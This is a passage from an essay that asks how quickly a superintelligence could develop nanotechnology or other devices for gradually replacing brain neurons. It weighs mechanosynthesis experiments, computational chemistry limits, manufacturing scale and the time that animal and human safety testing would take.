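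The collaboration produced many calculations but very few experiments. A computational physicist who writes as titotal describes its work in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023). One of the collaboration's papers simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms bonded to the surface easily, but in four out of five attempts they came away with the tool when it pulled back. The simulations also showed that two such tools would fuse if their tips met. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

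The only experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, struggled with a more basic step, imaging the diamond surface, which researchers must do to tell whether they have placed an atom. Ten months of work produced only a few poor images. The group then switched to silicon, where it had more success and used mechanical force to flip a tiny switch on the surface. By 2023 titotal considered the field "fairly dead".

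Research on mechanosynthesis has since revived. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports transferring pairs of carbon atoms to chosen sites on hydrogen-coated silicon, first one pair, then several in a pattern, and then adding more pairs to build short carbon chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Freitas and Merkle, deals with both adding and removing atoms, the two operations that the Cryonics example depends on.

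The carbon chains show that a second piece can be placed after the first, which was one of the things titotal doubted. They are still very far from a machine. Freitas estimated that a simple two-armed assembler would contain about 16 million atoms, even with its power and instructions supplied from outside. Progress has also been slow. The National Research Council reported that scientists had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon by 2004, so going from single atoms to short chains took about two decades.

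Molecular machines that work in water are further along. Chemists can fold DNA into cubes, flasks and other shapes, and one team used a DNA robot to attack tumours in mice. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and lets it go in response to changes in acidity. AI has made the most difference with proteins. Neural networks can predict the shapes of most natural proteins and help design new ones that stick to a chosen target. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures. But designing a protein that sticks to one molecule is much easier than designing a machine that records a neuron's activity and predicts what it will do next.

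### The case that a superintelligence would be quick

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could start with proteins and work up to much stronger machines. It would design proteins, have cells or laboratories make them, use those proteins to assemble tools from tougher materials, and use the tools to build better tools. Drexler's plan also began with molecular machines in liquid. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as mostly a thinking problem and do not expect the testing to take long. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects superhuman AIs to develop technology of this kind within a year or two of starting to invent their own successors.

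*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues that a fast-thinking AI could work around slow experiments. It could run many rough tests in parallel instead of a few careful ones in sequence. It could engineer one bacterium to make a set of drugs instead of ordering each from a laboratory. It could also design a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right, and skip the test that would tell them apart. The page cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods.

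Another of its examples is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers took years to test the theory's prediction about starlight, but it had already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a good thinker did not need to wait for the test. The comparison is less helpful for nanotechnology because Einstein could calculate Mercury's orbit by hand, while chemists have known the equations behind chemical reactions for about a century and still cannot solve them exactly for most molecules.

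The difficulty is that every electron affects every other. If a program divides space into a grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and 28 electrons have

1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which also become expensive. Suppose that a fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. If the cost grows with the third power of the number of electrons for the fast method and the fourth power for the accurate one, then:

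| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A typical enzyme has tens of thousands of electrons. Better algorithms would help, but nobody knows by how much.

Defenders of a fast path reasonably reply that engineers rarely need an exact solution. They could simulate in detail only the few atoms that react, and treat the rest more simply. AI learned to predict protein shapes from examples of known proteins, without solving the equations. A designer can also choose structures that are easy to predict. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods partly because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronic computers. But structures that are easy to predict can be hard to build, as the Nottingham experiments showed when diamond proved almost unworkable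 in the laboratory.

### The case that it would be slow

titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it is possible at all. AI would speed up the calculations and some of the laboratory work. But people would still have to order parts, prepare samples, repair equipment and find out why the last experiment failed. A fully automated laboratory could do those jobs, but someone would have to build it first, without the help of nanotechnology.

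Titotal also does not think that protein machines would solve the basic chemistry problems. If two tools fuse when their tips meet, mounting them on a protein arm would not help, because the arm is floppy and would hold them less steadily than a laboratory instrument does.

Most of this argument concerns the next decade or so and assumes that AI does not rapidly improve itself. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post object that this leaves out the superintelligence Yudkowsky has in mind. One points out that a simulation that takes several weeks would hardly stop a patient AI. Another says that an AI might need much more powerful computers to invent nanotechnology, but might need nanotechnology to build those computers. Eth describes the same loop more hopefully. Better computers help researchers simulate materials, and better materials make better computers, so each could improve a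 little at a time.

A superintelligence working only from theory would probably have made the same mistake with diamond, so it could not skip experiments. But the mistake set Moriarty's group back less than a year, and an AI with a hundred laboratories could have tried diamond, silicon and many other materials at once.

Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has estimated how long an AI with specified abilities would need to develop a particular technology. It suggests starting with AIs that only match top human experts. If a billion of those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a superintelligence surely could too. Until someone makes a detailed estimate of this kind, both "a year or two" and 60 years are guesses.

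Freitas's 16-year plan allows a rough estimate of how long a superintelligence would need. If a quarter of that time went to experiments and construction, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need four years. If the plan took twice as long, as Freitas warned it might, the AI would need eight. Running experiments in parallel could shorten either figure. The plan would produce only a simple nanofactory, and someone would still have to design and test the brain devices.

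### Routes that don't need diamond

Another commenter on titotal's post argues that engineered bacteria could do much of what people expect from diamond machines. The commenter was discussing weapons, but the point also applies to medicine, so a superintelligence helping with gradual replacement could use whichever technology worked first.

Engineered cells already copy themselves, feed on glucose and repair damage. Some can cross from the blood into the brain, as the immune cells that carried electronics into mouse brains did. But a cell's genes and proteins take minutes or hours to switch one another on and off, which is far too slow to imitate a neuron's spikes. An engineered neuron would be fast enough, but it would leave the patient with a biological brain and would have to acquire the old cell's memories somehow. Engineered cells are therefore more useful for delivering and maintaining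 devices than for replacing neurons.

Protein devices could read and control neurons, as they already do in voltage imaging and optogenetics. The neuron makes these proteins itself from added genes, so nobody has to manufacture a sensor or push it through the cell's membrane. But something nearby has to supply and detect the light, and the genes have to reach nearly every neuron. Today's viruses reach far fewer when delivered through the bloodstream.

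Chip factories can already make the electronics for dense conventional implants, but enough electrodes to record every neuron from outside the cells would overheat the brain.

| Route | Physical limits | Path from today's tools | Speed of development | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond-like nanorobots | Probably allow some designs | Only the earliest steps done | Depends on chemistry that nobody has tested | Unknown |
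| Engineered cells | Clearly allow the cells, but not fast computing | Short for delivery, long for replacement | Cells take days to months to grow and test | Compatible with tissue, but could multiply or provoke the immune system |
| Protein devices | Allow reading and writing spikes | Working in animals | AI already speeds up design | Immune reactions and effects on the neuron |
| Conventional implants | Heat limits the number of electrodes | Working in people on a small scale | Factories exist | Scarring, displaced tissue and heat |

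A combination looks more promising than any one of these. Proteins inside the neuron could turn its voltage into light, tiny chips nearby could read the light and send signals back, and a computer outside the skull could run the model. Researchers have made early versions of each part work separately. The first two claims are much easier to believe for this combination than for diamond nanorobots. It helps less with safety, because the patient would need both gene therapy and billions of implants.

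### Making enough of them

A brain would need about 10¹¹ devices at one per neuron, or about 10¹⁴ at one per synapse. The table uses the device sizes from *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* and the same density as before, 2 grams per cubic centimetre.

| | One per neuron | One per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Volume of each | 10 cubic micrometres | 0.5 cubic micrometres |
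| Total volume | 1 cubic centimetre | 50 cubic centimetres |
| Total mass | 2 grams | 100 grams |
| Production rate to finish in a year | 3,200 per second | 3.2 million per second |

The devices would require little material but a huge number of assembly steps. At 50 billion atoms per device, the devices for every synapse would contain 5 × 10²⁴ atoms. A single assembler placing a million atoms per second, as Drexler hoped, would need 160 billion years to build them all. Finishing in one year would take 160 billion assemblers. Using Freitas's figure for the size of an assembler, together they would weigh about 0.05 milligrams, not counting the equipment to power and supply them.

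Making enough assemblers would be the hard part. A factory making one per second would take 5,000 years. If each assembler could build another, their number would double each round, and 37 doublings from a single assembler would produce about 140 billion. At one doubling per hour, the rate that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Drexler's designs, this would take about a day and a half. At one doubling per week, it would take less than nine months. Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* calls this exponential manufacturing and explains that the tools can stay simple because their instructions come from outside.

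The devices would not have to reproduce inside the patient's head, and they would be far safer if they could not. A factory could build them instead. According to the Foresight Institute, later studies by supporters of molecular manufacturing have favoured desktop factories over self-reproducing microscopic machines. A factory is also easier to supply. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a free-living machine made largely of a rare element would struggle to find more of it, much as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

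Chip factories offer another way to make things in huge numbers, because they print a whole wafer of circuits together. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 7 × 10¹⁰ square micrometres. If each device were 5 micrometres wide, then

7 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 25 ≈ 2.8 billion devices per wafer

so 86 billion would fit on about 30 wafers, ignoring the gaps between them. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. Even 10¹⁴ devices, each covering one square micrometre, would need only about 1,400.

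Self-copying machines are therefore unnecessary if flat silicon chips are good enough. A chip 5 micrometres wide has room for a few thousand transistors, about as many as the earliest microprocessors had. That may be enough to detect and send spikes. A model of the neuron would need far more, because 2,000 synapses at 16 bytes each take up 32,000 bytes. The model would therefore have to run outside the head. Factories would also have to separate the chips without damaging them, and the chips would still have to reach the right neurons.

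### Tests in animals and people

Even if a superintelligence delivered a finished design tomorrow, doctors would need to know what the devices do to a living brain over months and years.

| Test | What it could reveal | Could a superintelligence shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices among neurons in a dish | Poisoning, overheating, wear | Mostly, by testing thousands of versions at once under harsh conditions |
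| Devices implanted in mice | Blocked blood vessels, immune reactions, scars, broken fragments | Partly, but scars take months to develop |
| Models running beside living neurons in mice | Wrong predictions, slow drift | Partly, but slow drift takes months to appear |
| Replacement of neurons in mice | Seizures, lost memories, poor learning | Partly. Seizures may appear in days, but a mouse lives about two years |
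| Replacement in monkeys or other large animals | Problems with long axons, large brains and complex skills | Only a little |
| Brief overrides, then small replacements, in volunteers | Changes in speech, mood or experience | Only a little |
| Long-term follow-up of volunteers | Slow changes in memory and personality | Hardly at all |

Faults in individual devices would be the easiest to find, because each animal would contain so many devices. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons. If one device in a million failed dangerously each year, a mouse with a device at every neuron would have about 70 failures a year, which engineers could easily detect. At the same rate, a person would have about 86,000 a year, so it would be valuable to find the fault in mice first.

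Problems that affect the whole patient are much harder to find. If the operation caused a serious personality change in one patient out of 100, doctors would need about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A superintelligence could help treat all 300 at once, but researchers would still have to follow some of them for years to catch slow changes.

Simulation could replace some of the tests. Merkle expects this for reviving frozen patients, because doctors would have to test the procedure on people, which would be unethical without simulating it first. For gradual replacement, simulation could show where heat builds up or how a faulty device affects its neighbours. It could not easily show whether a person's memories survive. An AI that could simulate a particular brain accurately enough for that would already have most of what it needs to upload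 the person without replacing any neurons.

Researchers could begin work on monkeys while the first mice were still ageing, and doctors could begin with patients who already needed brain surgery. With a year of animal work before the first volunteers and two or three years of follow-up, careful testing would take three or four years even if the first design worked. Each serious redesign could add months or years. People with a terminal illness might reasonably accept the operation sooner, before anyone had measured its risks.
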